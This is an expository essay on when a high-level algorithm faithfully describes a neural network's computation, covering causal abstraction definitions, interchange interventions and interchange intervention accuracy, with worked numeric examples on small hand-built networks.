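# When a High-Level Description of a Neural Network Faithfully Stands In for Its Computation

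## What it means for a description to stand in for a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers that govern those steps, called weights, until the network produces the right outputs. To explain how a trained network works, researchers often describe it as a short algorithm, such as "it compares these two items, stores the result, and uses it later". Such a description can match every output and still be wrong about how the network computes them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain networks by taking their internal computation apart, and one of its central problems is to establish what makes a description of that computation correct.

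### Knowing every number

The input to a network is a list of numbers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the list before it and usually applies a fixed function to the sums (replacing negative numbers with zero is a common one), which gives a new list. The numbers in these lists are the activations, and the last list is the output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check on paper. Their network takes two truth values $p$ and $q$, with 1 for True and 0 for False, and works out whether both are true:

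$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.$$

A value of $o$ above zero means True. When both inputs are true, $o$ is 0.05. For the other three input combinations, it is −0.5, −0.45 and −1, so the network's output is correct for all four.

A large language model has billions of weights, but anyone who holds them can compute any activation exactly, overwrite it and run the rest of the model again. Neuroscientists have far less access to a brain. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat the field as peculiar because researchers have complete formal knowledge of a model without understanding it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) say that a language model could be written out as a single enormous function, but that this would be useless for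 explaining what the model does in a particular context. A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab points out that teachers often walk students through the arithmetic, and that this is a perfectly good explanation of its kind. But it doesn't tell anyone whether the model handles a certain kind of input, treats groups of people fairly, or is safe to deploy.

The vision scientist David Marr gave cognitive science a vocabulary for this gap in 1982. He separated what a system computes and why (the computational level) from the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical machinery that carries them out (the implementation level). We can inspect a network's implementation directly, and the task often determines the computational level, so the algorithm is what remains to be found. Marr's levels fit networks only loosely, since networks blur the line between algorithm and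 implementation, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

Philosophers also use "implementation" to mean the relation between a system and a computation it carries out, which is different from Marr's bottom level. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers an account of this relation that considers both brains and machines. Interpretability researchers ask what it would take for a network to implement an algorithm. The same question arises for brains, but researchers have much better access to networks.

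### Two models of one system

An algorithm and a network are easier to compare when both are written as a set of variables and functions that compute the later variables from the earlier ones. The network written this way is the low-level model. Its variables are activations and its functions are the layer arithmetic. The algorithm proposed as a description of the network is the high-level model, and it usually has only a few variables. For the small network above, an obvious candidate has a variable $V_1$ that holds $p$, a variable $V_2$ that holds $q$, and an output that is True when both $p$ and $q$ are True. The proposal must also include where in the network each variable is located. Suppose $V_1$ is at $h_1$ and $V_2$ is at $h_2$.

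An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything after it run as usual. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it as replacing the function that computes the variable with a constant and leaving the other functions alone. Interventions let us ask counterfactual questions, such as what the output would have been on the same input if the variable had held a different value.

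Answering those questions distinguishes causes from mere correlates. Millière and Buckner take from the philosophy of science the idea that X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Reading activations without intervening on them can't establish that. They compare it to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't be evidence that the pond represents the word.

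### Same outputs, different insides

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of a network that adds three numbers without error. One program that does this computes and stores $x+y$, then adds $z$, while another computes and stores $y+z$, then adds $x$. Testing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish these programs, because they give the same output for every input.

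Intervening on the stored value can distinguish the two programs. The Stanford tutorial uses the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6). Both programs output 9 on the first input. The intervention runs each program on the first input but replaces its stored value with the one it stores on the second. The first program's stored value changes from 1 + 3 = 4 to 4 + 5 = 9, so it outputs 9 + 5 = 14. The second program's stored value changes from 3 + 5 = 8 to 5 + 6 = 11, so it outputs 1 + 11 = 12. If the same replacement at some location in the network yields 14, that is some evidence that the location holds $x+y$.

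The example in the 2021 paper uses the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and both programs output 12 after the replacement. Their outputs match whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount, so telling the programs apart requires a pair of inputs in which those numbers change by different amounts.

There can also be more than two candidate programs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly, and wrote out the possible orders of addition as separate high-level models. They note that there are infinitely many candidates, because one can always add useless steps to an algorithm. A model with no internal variables, which only maps the three numbers to their sum, is trivially faithful to the network's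 internal computation because it doesn't describe any of it. A description with more structure can be wrong in more ways, and passing a test is evidence for a description only if it could have failed.

The standard word for a description that can stand in for a network is "faithful." *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) helped clarify the term by distinguishing faithful interpretations, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, from plausible ones, which convince people. An interpretation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, if engineers train a second system to imitate human explanations, its explanations will tend to sound good whatever the first system is doing. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness. People who could see whether an interpretation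 was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the interpretation.

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed answer to what a reasoning process is or when two of them are the same, so they identified the assumptions that earlier work had relied on. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They list this assumption without endorsing it, and the two adding programs are a counterexample to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi later distinguished two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires the same outputs, while explanatory faithfulness requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's internal steps, which they define by comparing the intermediate values the explanation yields with the model's actual activations. The theory of causal abstraction, which defines the relation between a high-level model and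 the network exactly, also requires the two to respond alike to interventions.

### Leaks

Programmers say that an abstraction "leaks" where the simplification stops working. In *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002), Joel Spolsky writes that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His first example is TCP, the internet protocol that delivers data reliably even though the layer beneath it loses and reorders messages. A programmer can treat delivery as certain until the network cable is cut.

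A leak in a description of a network is an input or intervention, within the description's claimed scope, on which the high-level model and the network disagree. Spolsky uses the term more broadly. One of his examples is a database query that runs thousands of times slower than a logically equivalent one. A message that never arrives would count as a leak here, but the slow query would not, because an algorithm written as variables and functions does not specify running time.

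Some leaks show up in behaviour, when the network and the high-level model give different outputs on an ordinary input. Enough testing may find these. Other leaks show up only under intervention, and the small network from the start has only this kind. Suppose we run it on the input (False, True) but replace $h_1$ with the value it takes on (True, False). In the high-level model, $V_1$ becomes True, $V_2$ is already True, and the output is True. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.45, $h_2$ stays at 0.5, and $o$ is −0.05, which means False.

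Geiger and colleagues check all 32 replacements of this kind, 16 ordered pairs of inputs for each of the two variables, and find that 6 disagree with the algorithm. (Four of the six give exactly zero, which doesn't clear the threshold.) The disagreements occur because each hidden number includes a small contribution from the other input, the two terms with weight 0.05, and the sum exceeds 1 only when both contributions are present. They then apply a single training step aimed at the problem. The weights change slightly, with 0.45 becoming 0.5012 for instance, and all 32 replacements now agree with the algorithm. The outputs on the four ordinary inputs stay the same, so the two networks have identical behaviour even though the description is true of only the second.

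The failing replacement puts the network in a state that no input could produce, because no input gives $h_1 = 0.45$ together with $h_2 = 0.5$. Someone who only feeds the network ordinary inputs will therefore never encounter this leak, and the description does them no harm. But the description is wrong that $h_1$ holds only $p$, and anyone who relies on this when editing $h_1$ can get unexpected results. The failure counts against the algorithm together with that placement, and another placement might do better.

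Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which by the pigeonhole principle means the two must deviate on some inputs. This doesn't work as a proof, because losing a detail does no damage when the detail makes no difference to the outcome. The high-level model of the retrained network, for example, discards every decimal and still gets all 32 replacements right. The argument is much safer as a forecast about large networks. Either way, their practical advice is sound. They advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which tasks and which regions of the input space an interpretation is faithful enough to use. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues add that the standard should depend on the use, since safety may require a perfect match on some inputs.

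### Hierarchical equality

The adding and AND examples are a bit too easy, and work on causal abstraction often turns to a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have long used to study relational reasoning. The input is four items $w, x, y, z$. The question is whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) equals the relation within the second. For (triangle, square, triangle, square) both pairs differ, so the answer is True. For (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) one pair matches and the other doesn't, so the answer is False. The obvious algorithm has three steps:

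1. Check whether $w = x$ and store the answer.
2. Check whether $y = z$ and store the answer.
3. Output whether the two stored answers are equal.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a simple network that solves the task perfectly, then asked whether it does so by computing $w = x$ and $y = z$, as people perhaps do. Correct outputs can't settle this, because three shapes allow only 81 possible inputs, and a table with 81 rows would do equally well without comparing anything. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues remark of a network trained on this task that looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. A counterfactual would help. If we set the first stored answer to "different" on (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the three-step algorithm outputs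 True instead of False. We can then check whether changing something in the network has the same effect.

The answer matters first for prediction. If someone adds a hexagon, the three-step algorithm handles the new shape unchanged, while the table has no row for it. Knowing which of them the network resembles therefore helps more with predicting its response than rechecking the 81 correct outputs. Geiger and colleagues, who trained the network, write that a positive answer can provide guarantees about how a model will behave. That seems right within the scope where the description has been shown to hold, but the hexagon may well lie outside it.

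It also matters to anyone who wants to change the network. An engineer who wants to alter how the network handles the first pair needs to know that it stores an answer for that pair, where that answer is, and that overwriting it affects nothing else.

Most people affected by a model will never do either of these things and must rely on someone else's account of how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an interpretation of that prediction, and believes the interpretation reflects the model's reasoning. An interpretation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, since nothing about it would give the judge a reason to doubt it.

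## Stating the claim: the definition of causal abstraction

Testing whether a network carries out the three-step equality algorithm requires an exact statement of that claim, which the theory of causal abstraction provides. Researchers reached the current definition in stages, tightening it when they found pairs of models that met the old definition but plainly shouldn't have.

### Two routes to one state

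The network and the algorithm, written as variables and functions, are both causal models, and their functions are called mechanisms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* writes the equality algorithm this way for binary inputs, so there are only two shapes, 0 and 1. The inputs are $A_1$ to $A_4$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ store the answers for the two pairs (1 for a match, 0 otherwise), and the output $C$ is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$ and 0 otherwise.

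Running a model $\mathcal{M}$ means computing the value of every variable in order, and $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{M})$ is the full list of those values. An intervention $i$ turns $\mathcal{M}$ into a new model, $\mathcal{M}_i$, which we can also run. Giving the model an input is also an intervention, since it fixes the variables that depend on no other variables.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm. Comparing them takes two maps. The first, $\tau$, turns a full state of the network into a full state of the algorithm. The second, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The requirement is that

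$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and convert the resulting state. On the right, we convert the intervention and run the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state, including the intermediate variables.

The small AND network, with its original weights, fails this requirement. When $i$ sets the inputs to (False, True) and $h_1$ to 0.45, the left-hand route gives False and the right-hand route gives True. One mismatch refutes an exact claim, though approximate versions of the definition also exist.

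The map $\omega$ doesn't have to be defined for every intervention on the low-level model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, whom a campaign tries to influence with two advertisements. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, the number of votes from each group and the winner. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models. Changing one person's vote has no obvious counterpart in a model that only has group totals, so $\omega$ leaves it out.

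### What each added condition rules out

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the two-route requirement in 2017 and called it exact transformation. They worked with probabilistic models, where outside factors vary at random, and required both routes to give the same probability distribution. Beckers and Halpern showed that this requirement is far too permissive.

They take two unrelated models and permit only the empty intervention, which leaves a model unchanged. They choose the probabilities so that each model always ends up in one particular state, and let $\tau$ map every state of one model to that single state of the other. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other.

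Part of the trouble is that we can choose the probabilities. A model that always outputs False matches the AND network perfectly if the inputs are never both true. Beckers and Halpern therefore require that, for every distribution over the low-level model's outside factors, some high-level distribution makes the two routes agree. They call a transformation that meets this requirement uniform. As far as I can see from the definition, the requirement doesn't exclude the unrelated pair by itself, because a $\tau$ that sends everything to one state gives the same result whatever the distribution.

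A further condition, that $\tau$ be surjective, excludes the pair. Surjectivity means that every high-level state corresponds to some low-level state. The condition also keeps invented detail out of the high-level model. Without it, the model could contain an extra switch that is on in every state $\tau$ reaches, along with arbitrary mechanisms for what happens when the switch is off.

The free choice of $\omega$ causes a different problem. In one of Beckers and Halpern's models, $X_2$ copies $X_1$. In another, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. Suppose the only interventions allowed are setting $X_1$ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If $\omega$ pairs "set $X_1$ to 0" with "set both to 0", each model counts as an abstraction of the other, even though $X_1$ causes $X_2$ in only one of them.

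They fix this by letting $\tau$ determine $\omega$. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if $\tau$ maps the low-level states compatible with the low-level intervention onto exactly the high-level states compatible with the high-level one. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes that group's total, so it corresponds to setting the total. Fixing a single vote in favour leaves the total anywhere from 1 to 33, which matches no high-level intervention. A model that meets this condition, with surjective maps for both the states and the outside factors, is a $\tau$-abstraction.

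A $\tau$-abstraction still lets the researcher choose which eligible interventions to permit. Strong abstraction removes that choice by requiring every low-level intervention with a counterpart to satisfy the two-route requirement. Every high-level intervention must also be the counterpart of a low-level one, which rules out high-level variables that can't be set independently. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and a high-level model with two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Fixing the first number means fixing the pixels that the two halves share, which limits the second number.

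Constructive abstraction also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. Low-level variables that belong to no group are ignored. Beckers and Halpern consider this the version most likely to be useful in practice. They conjecture that strong abstraction implies it, given some minor technical conditions.

*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) adapts the definition to neural networks. It leaves out probability because it covers only deterministic networks. It also allows a broader kind of intervention and lets the maps be partial, so some low-level values may have no high-level counterpart. Lorenz and Tull have since proposed a unified treatment of such definitions using category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving maps.

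### A network that passes exactly

Under constructive abstraction, a researcher only has to specify an alignment. For each high-level variable, the alignment gives a group of neurons and a map from the group's values to the variable's values. The alignment determines both $\tau$ and $\omega$.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* includes a network, built by hand, that we can check completely. It takes four binary inputs. Its first hidden layer computes the differences within each pair, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

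$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. Write $d_1$ for $h_1 + h_2$ and $d_2$ for $h_3 + h_4$, so that each is 1 when its pair differs. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1)$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

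$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99(d_1 + d_2)\big).$$

An output of zero means True, and a positive output means False.

| First pair | Second pair | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Network's output $y$ | Meaning | Circuit's output $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | True | 1 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | False | 0 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | False | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | True | 1 |

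The last two output weights appear in the paper as 0.99, without the minus sign. With positive weights, the network would output 1.98, which means False, when both pairs differ, and the example would fail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a larger version of the network, and their output formula includes the minus signs.

The alignment matches each $A_i$ to $x_i$, $B_1$ to the pair $(h_1, h_2)$, $B_2$ to the pair $(h_3, h_4)$, and $C$ to $y$. A pair means "same" if its two values are equal and "different" otherwise. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

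The input (1, 1, 1, 0) shows how the circuit is a constructive abstraction. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so $y$ is 0.01 and the answer is False. If we set $(h_1, h_2)$ to (1, 0), which means "different", then $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1, $y$ falls to 0, and the answer becomes True. Setting $B_1$ to 0 in the circuit has the same effect. The other cases work too, because the first hidden layer affects the output only through $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the table covers all four combinations of those. Setting $y$ directly corresponds to setting $C$.

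This argument requires the maps for $B_1$ and $B_2$ to be partial, covering only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the values that binary inputs can produce. If $(h_1, h_2)$ is set to (5, 5), the equality rule maps it to "same", but $d_1$ is 10. When the second pair matches, $y$ is then 0.1 and the network's answer is False, whereas the circuit's answer is True. No other rule would work for every value either. With $(h_1, h_2)$ at (1000, 0), the network's answer is False whether or not the second pair matches, and neither "same" nor "different" would have that effect in the circuit.

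The larger network of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues handles three shapes, and represents each shape by a pair of arbitrary numbers. They checked it with code on all 81 inputs, on the $81^2 = 6{,}561$ combinations of an input with a stored answer taken from another input, and on the $81^3 = 531{,}441$ combinations in which both stored answers come from other inputs. (The printed rule for reading the output seems to have True and False reversed, since the output is positive when exactly one pair matches.)

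### Three ways to discard detail

The circuit has far less detail than the network, and the alignment discards the extra detail in three ways. Marginalization removes variables, such as the second hidden layer, and connects their inputs directly to their outputs. Variable merge combines several variables, such as $h_1$ and $h_2$, into one. Value merge treats several values of a variable as the same value, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both mean "different". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of these three operations.

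Merging values is safe only if the merged values have the same effects on everything the high-level model keeps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that crimson causes the pecking would be misleading, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. So merging the shades into "red" improves the explanation.

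The preprint by Geiger and colleagues gives an example of an alignment that merges values it should keep separate. The low-level model has a variable $X$, which is 0 or 1, and a variable $Y$ equal to $X + 2$. The alignment leaves $Y$ unchanged but maps both values of $X$ to True. Setting $X$ to 0 makes $Y$ equal 2, and setting $X$ to 1 makes it 3. In the high-level model both interventions become "set it to True", and a single intervention can't produce two different values of $Y$. No choice of high-level mechanisms can fix this, because the alignment discards the distinction that determines $Y$.

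The same mistake occurs in an example that the journal version presents as a success. A network outputs the larger of two positive numbers by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $x_1 + x_2$, then halving their sum. The paper drops the third quantity, merges the first two into one variable, and then merges that variable's values so that it records only which input is larger. The resulting algorithm outputs $x_1$ if the variable is "first" and $x_2$ otherwise.

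This algorithm gives the right output for every input. But suppose we run the network on (1, 2) and replace the merged pair with its value on (4, 1), which is (3, 0). The network then outputs $\tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 3$. The corresponding replacement in the algorithm changes the stored answer to "first", so the algorithm outputs 1. The outputs differ because the pair also holds the size of the difference between the two numbers, which the network uses. The final merge therefore fails the paper's definition unless we exclude interventions on the merged variable.

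An alignment can also fail because the chosen neurons hold too little information. In the hand-built equality network, a variable holding the value of $x_1$ cannot be aligned with $(h_1, h_2)$, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce the pair (0, 0), but the variable would have to be 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that when two inputs conflict in this way, the abstraction relation doesn't hold for that alignment.

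### Variables spread over many neurons

So far, each high-level variable has had its own neurons. In trained networks, one neuron usually contributes to several variables and each variable is spread over many neurons, so non-overlapping groups of neurons can't separate the variables.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model that computes AND after rotating its two binary inputs by 20 degrees. With rounded numbers,

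$$y_1 = 0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and the output is 1 exactly when $1.28y_1 + 0.60y_2 = 2$. That weighted sum works out to $x_1 + x_2$, so the model is correct on every input. But $y_1$ doesn't hold $x_1$. If we run the model on (0, 1) and replace $y_1$ with its value on (1, 0), the sum is about 1.77 and the output is 0. If $y_1$ held $x_1$ and nothing else, the output would be 1.

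The solution is to change the coordinates before drawing up the alignment. A translation is a reversible map $\tau$ from the states of a model to states described by new variables. If $\mathcal{F}$ stands for all the original mechanisms together, the mechanisms for the new variables are

$$\mathcal{F}^*(v^*) = \tau\big(\mathcal{F}(\tau^{-1}(v^*))\big).$$

The translated model converts the new state to the old variables, applies the old mechanisms, and converts the result back to the new ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that this model is always an exact transformation of the original, which makes sense because a reversible map loses no information. In the AND example, rotating $(y_1, y_2)$ back by 20 degrees gives one coordinate that holds $x_1$ and another that holds $x_2$, so the obvious algorithm fits exactly.

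Setting one of the new coordinates usually means changing several neurons. On the input (0, 1), the neurons are at (0.34, 0.94). Setting the first new coordinate to 1 while keeping the second fixed moves them to (1.28, 0.60). The right values for the neurons depend on the second coordinate, so replacing the mechanisms of $y_1$ and $y_2$ with constants doesn't work. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore need a broader kind of intervention, which they call an interventional, that replaces old mechanisms with new ones that may depend on the old.

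Without limits, an interventional could rewrite the network in any way. The definition therefore uses only sets of interventionals that combine as ordinary interventions do. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must override the first. Fixing one digit of a number behaves this way, so we can treat each digit as a separate variable. Flipping a binary value doesn't, because a second flip undoes the first instead of replacing it.

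*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* combines the two ideas into a definition of implementation. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, where the translation comes from a suitable class. Another circuit in the same paper shows why the class matters. In this circuit, $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$.

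Yet a translation turns this circuit into the three-step equality circuit. Let $B_1$ be $D_1$, and let $B_2$ be 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. Setting $B_1$ to 1 means fixing $D_1$ at 1 and rewriting $D_2$ so that it compares only the second pair. Under such operations, every prediction of the equality circuit is correct. Many people would still hesitate to say that the original circuit works by the three-step algorithm. If translations are unrestricted, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the task.

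### Naming the wrong cause

A LessWrong post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, presents a case in which a formally valid abstraction seems to identify the wrong part of a model as the cause of its output. In one version of the example, two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are always equal. The low-level model copies $X_1$ into $S$ and $X_2$ into $T$, then outputs $T$, so $S$ has no effect. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, $M$, which copies the input and determines the output.

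Suppose someone matches $M$ to $S$. To carry out "set $M$ to 1" in the low-level model, they set both $S$ and $T$ to 1. The output becomes 1, as the high-level model predicts, and the prediction also holds for every other value and every permitted input. The description passes, and anyone who reads it will conclude that $S$ causes the output. If the inputs differ, say $X_1 = 0$ and $X_2 = 1$, that reader will predict 0, but the low-level model will output 1.

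The post claims that exact transformation, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it, has this weakness, and it does, because the definition accepts any $\omega$ that makes the two routes agree. Letting $\tau$ determine $\omega$ doesn't fix this, because setting $S$ and $T$ together still counts as setting $M$, and a researcher can leave "set $S$ alone" off the list of permitted interventions. Strong and constructive abstraction reject the description because setting $S$ alone also fixes $M$, so it must give the right result too. It gives the wrong one on the input (0, 0), where setting $S$ to 1 leaves the output at 0.

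Some of the difficulty remains even then. If someone matches $M$ to $S$ and $T$ as a group and assigns meanings only to (0, 0) and (1, 1), the high-level model is a constructive abstraction. It makes no false predictions about setting the group, but it does not show that $S$ is idle, so an engineer who edits only $S$ will be surprised when nothing happens.

In the comments, one reader points out that an abstraction's validity always depends on the set of inputs, because for any finite set, one can build another model that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on one more. The post's author agrees and finds this unsurprising, but says the post's complaint is about the original inputs, where $S$ already isn't the cause. Another reader suggests adding the condition $X_1 = X_2$ to the description. The author replies that this would make the predictions correct without making the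 explanation good.

That reply is right about the explanation, but the example doesn't show that interventions can't reveal the mechanism. Intervening on $S$ alone shows that $S$ is idle, without any new inputs. The problem is a definition that lets researchers omit this intervention.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines a similar freedom in causal modelling generally. In its opening dialogue, Sofia believes that a quantity A causes a quantity B, and she predicts what will happen if Omar sets B to 5. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his attempt only when the result agrees with her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if interventions are counted this way, no experiment could refute any causal model that fits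 the passively observed data.

A researcher studying a neural network knows which activations they overwrote, but they must still choose which overwriting counts as setting $M$. If they choose after seeing the results, they are in Sofia's position. A claim of causal abstraction is therefore testable only once it specifies the alignment, the class of translations and the full list of interventions it covers.

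## Testing the claim by swapping internal states

Even when a claim specifies its alignment and its interventions, a trained network usually has too many possible interventions to check them all. Activations are real numbers, so a single neuron has infinitely many possible values, most of which never occur when the network runs. Researchers therefore rely on interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's state on one input (the base) with its state on another (the source). The replacements in the adding programs and the small AND network were all interchange interventions.

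Many papers call this swap activation patching, a term that also covers overwriting activations with zeros or noise (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025, *MIB*). A swap has the advantage that the network produces every copied value on some input. But the combination of copied and original values can still be one the network does not normally produce, as in the AND example.

### The procedure

1. Choose a task that the network performs well, and a range of inputs.
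2. Write the high-level model as variables and functions, and check that it solves the task.
3. Propose an alignment by naming the part of the network that holds the variable under test.
4. Draw a base input and a source input.
5. Run the network on the source and record the state of the aligned part. Then run it on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded state, and let everything after it run as usual.
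6. Make the corresponding swap in the high-level model and compare the two outputs.
7. Repeat this for many pairs. The share of pairs on which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

Step 3 requires less than a full alignment, because it doesn't specify what each state of the aligned part means. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use the inputs to assign these meanings. The state the part has on a given input stands for the value the high-level variable has on that input, and states that no input produces have no meaning.

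If $N$ is the part of the network aligned with the variable $X$, and $D$ is the set of base and source pairs $(b, s)$, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{N\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{N\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when $N$ is set to its value on $s$, and $\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output after the same swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. The AND network agreed with its algorithm on 26 of 32 replacements, so its IIA was about 0.81. The extra training step raised it to 1. If every source is identical to its base, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out.

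Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA compares the network's output with the high-level model's answer after the swap, and uses nothing else from the high-level model. That model's other variables and functions could be quite different without changing the score, as long as its answers stayed the same. A high IIA for one variable is therefore evidence about that variable, and the rest of the algorithm has to be tested with separate swaps.

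### Several sources, and swaps inside swaps

We can test two variables together by taking each value from a different source. In the hand-built equality network with binary inputs, let the base be (0, 0, 0, 0). We copy $(h_1, h_2)$ from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0) and $(h_3, h_4)$ from a run on (0, 0, 0, 1). Both of the algorithm's stored answers become "different", so it outputs True. In the network, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are both 1 and $y$ is 0, which also means True.

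On this network, a single swap can reach the same state as the double swap. The four hidden units make up the whole layer, so we could swap only $(h_1, h_2)$ and use (0, 0, 0, 1) as the base. In a large network, the aligned parts are a small share of the state and the rest comes from the base, so a double swap can reach states that no single swap does.

A recursive swap uses a source run that already contains a swap. Suppose a program adds four numbers by storing $P = w + x$, storing $Q = P + y$, and outputting $Q + z$. We take $P = 9$ from a run on (4, 5, 0, 0) and put it into a run on (1, 1, 2, 7), where $Q$ becomes 11 instead of 4. We then copy that $Q$ into a run on the base (1, 2, 3, 4), and the program outputs 15. A network that computes $Q$ directly from the input, without using the place where it stores $P$, would output 8. The recursive swap therefore tests whether the network uses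 its stored $P$ to compute $Q$. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that path patching, which follows an effect along one route through a network, is a recursive swap.

### Counting the swaps on a small network

The hand-built network has 16 possible binary inputs, which give 256 ordered pairs of base and source, so we can compute its IIA exactly. We test the variable $B_1$, which records whether the first pair in an input matches.

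If we align $B_1$ with both $h_1$ and $h_2$, IIA is 1, because the equality circuit is an exact abstraction of the network under that alignment.

Now suppose we align $B_1$ with $h_1$ alone. $h_1$ is 1 only when the first pair is (1, 0), and $h_2$ is 1 only when the first pair is (0, 1). After the swap, $h_1$ comes from the source and $h_2$ from the base. The network treats the first pair as matching if their sum $d_1$ is 0 and as different if it is 1. The sum can also be 2, which never happens on an ordinary input. In that case, $y$ is 0.02 if the second pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, so the network again treats the first pair as different.

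The second pairs therefore make no difference to whether a swap succeeds, and we only have to check the 16 combinations of first pairs:

| Source's first pair | Value of $B_1$ | $h_1$ copied | Base (0, 0) | Base (1, 1) | Base (1, 0) | Base (0, 1) | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | same | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| (1, 1) | same | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| (1, 0) | different | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
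| (0, 1) | different | 0 | no | no | no | yes | 1 |

The total is 11 out of 16, or 176 of the 256 full pairs, so IIA is about 0.69.

If we swap nothing, the network gives its usual answer on the base. That answer matches the prediction whenever the base and the source have the same value of $B_1$, which happens in 8 of the 16 combinations, so swapping nothing scores 1/2. A score of 0.69 is only three eighths of the way from 1/2 to a perfect score, so it doesn't show that the description is mostly right.

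### Choosing sources and baselines

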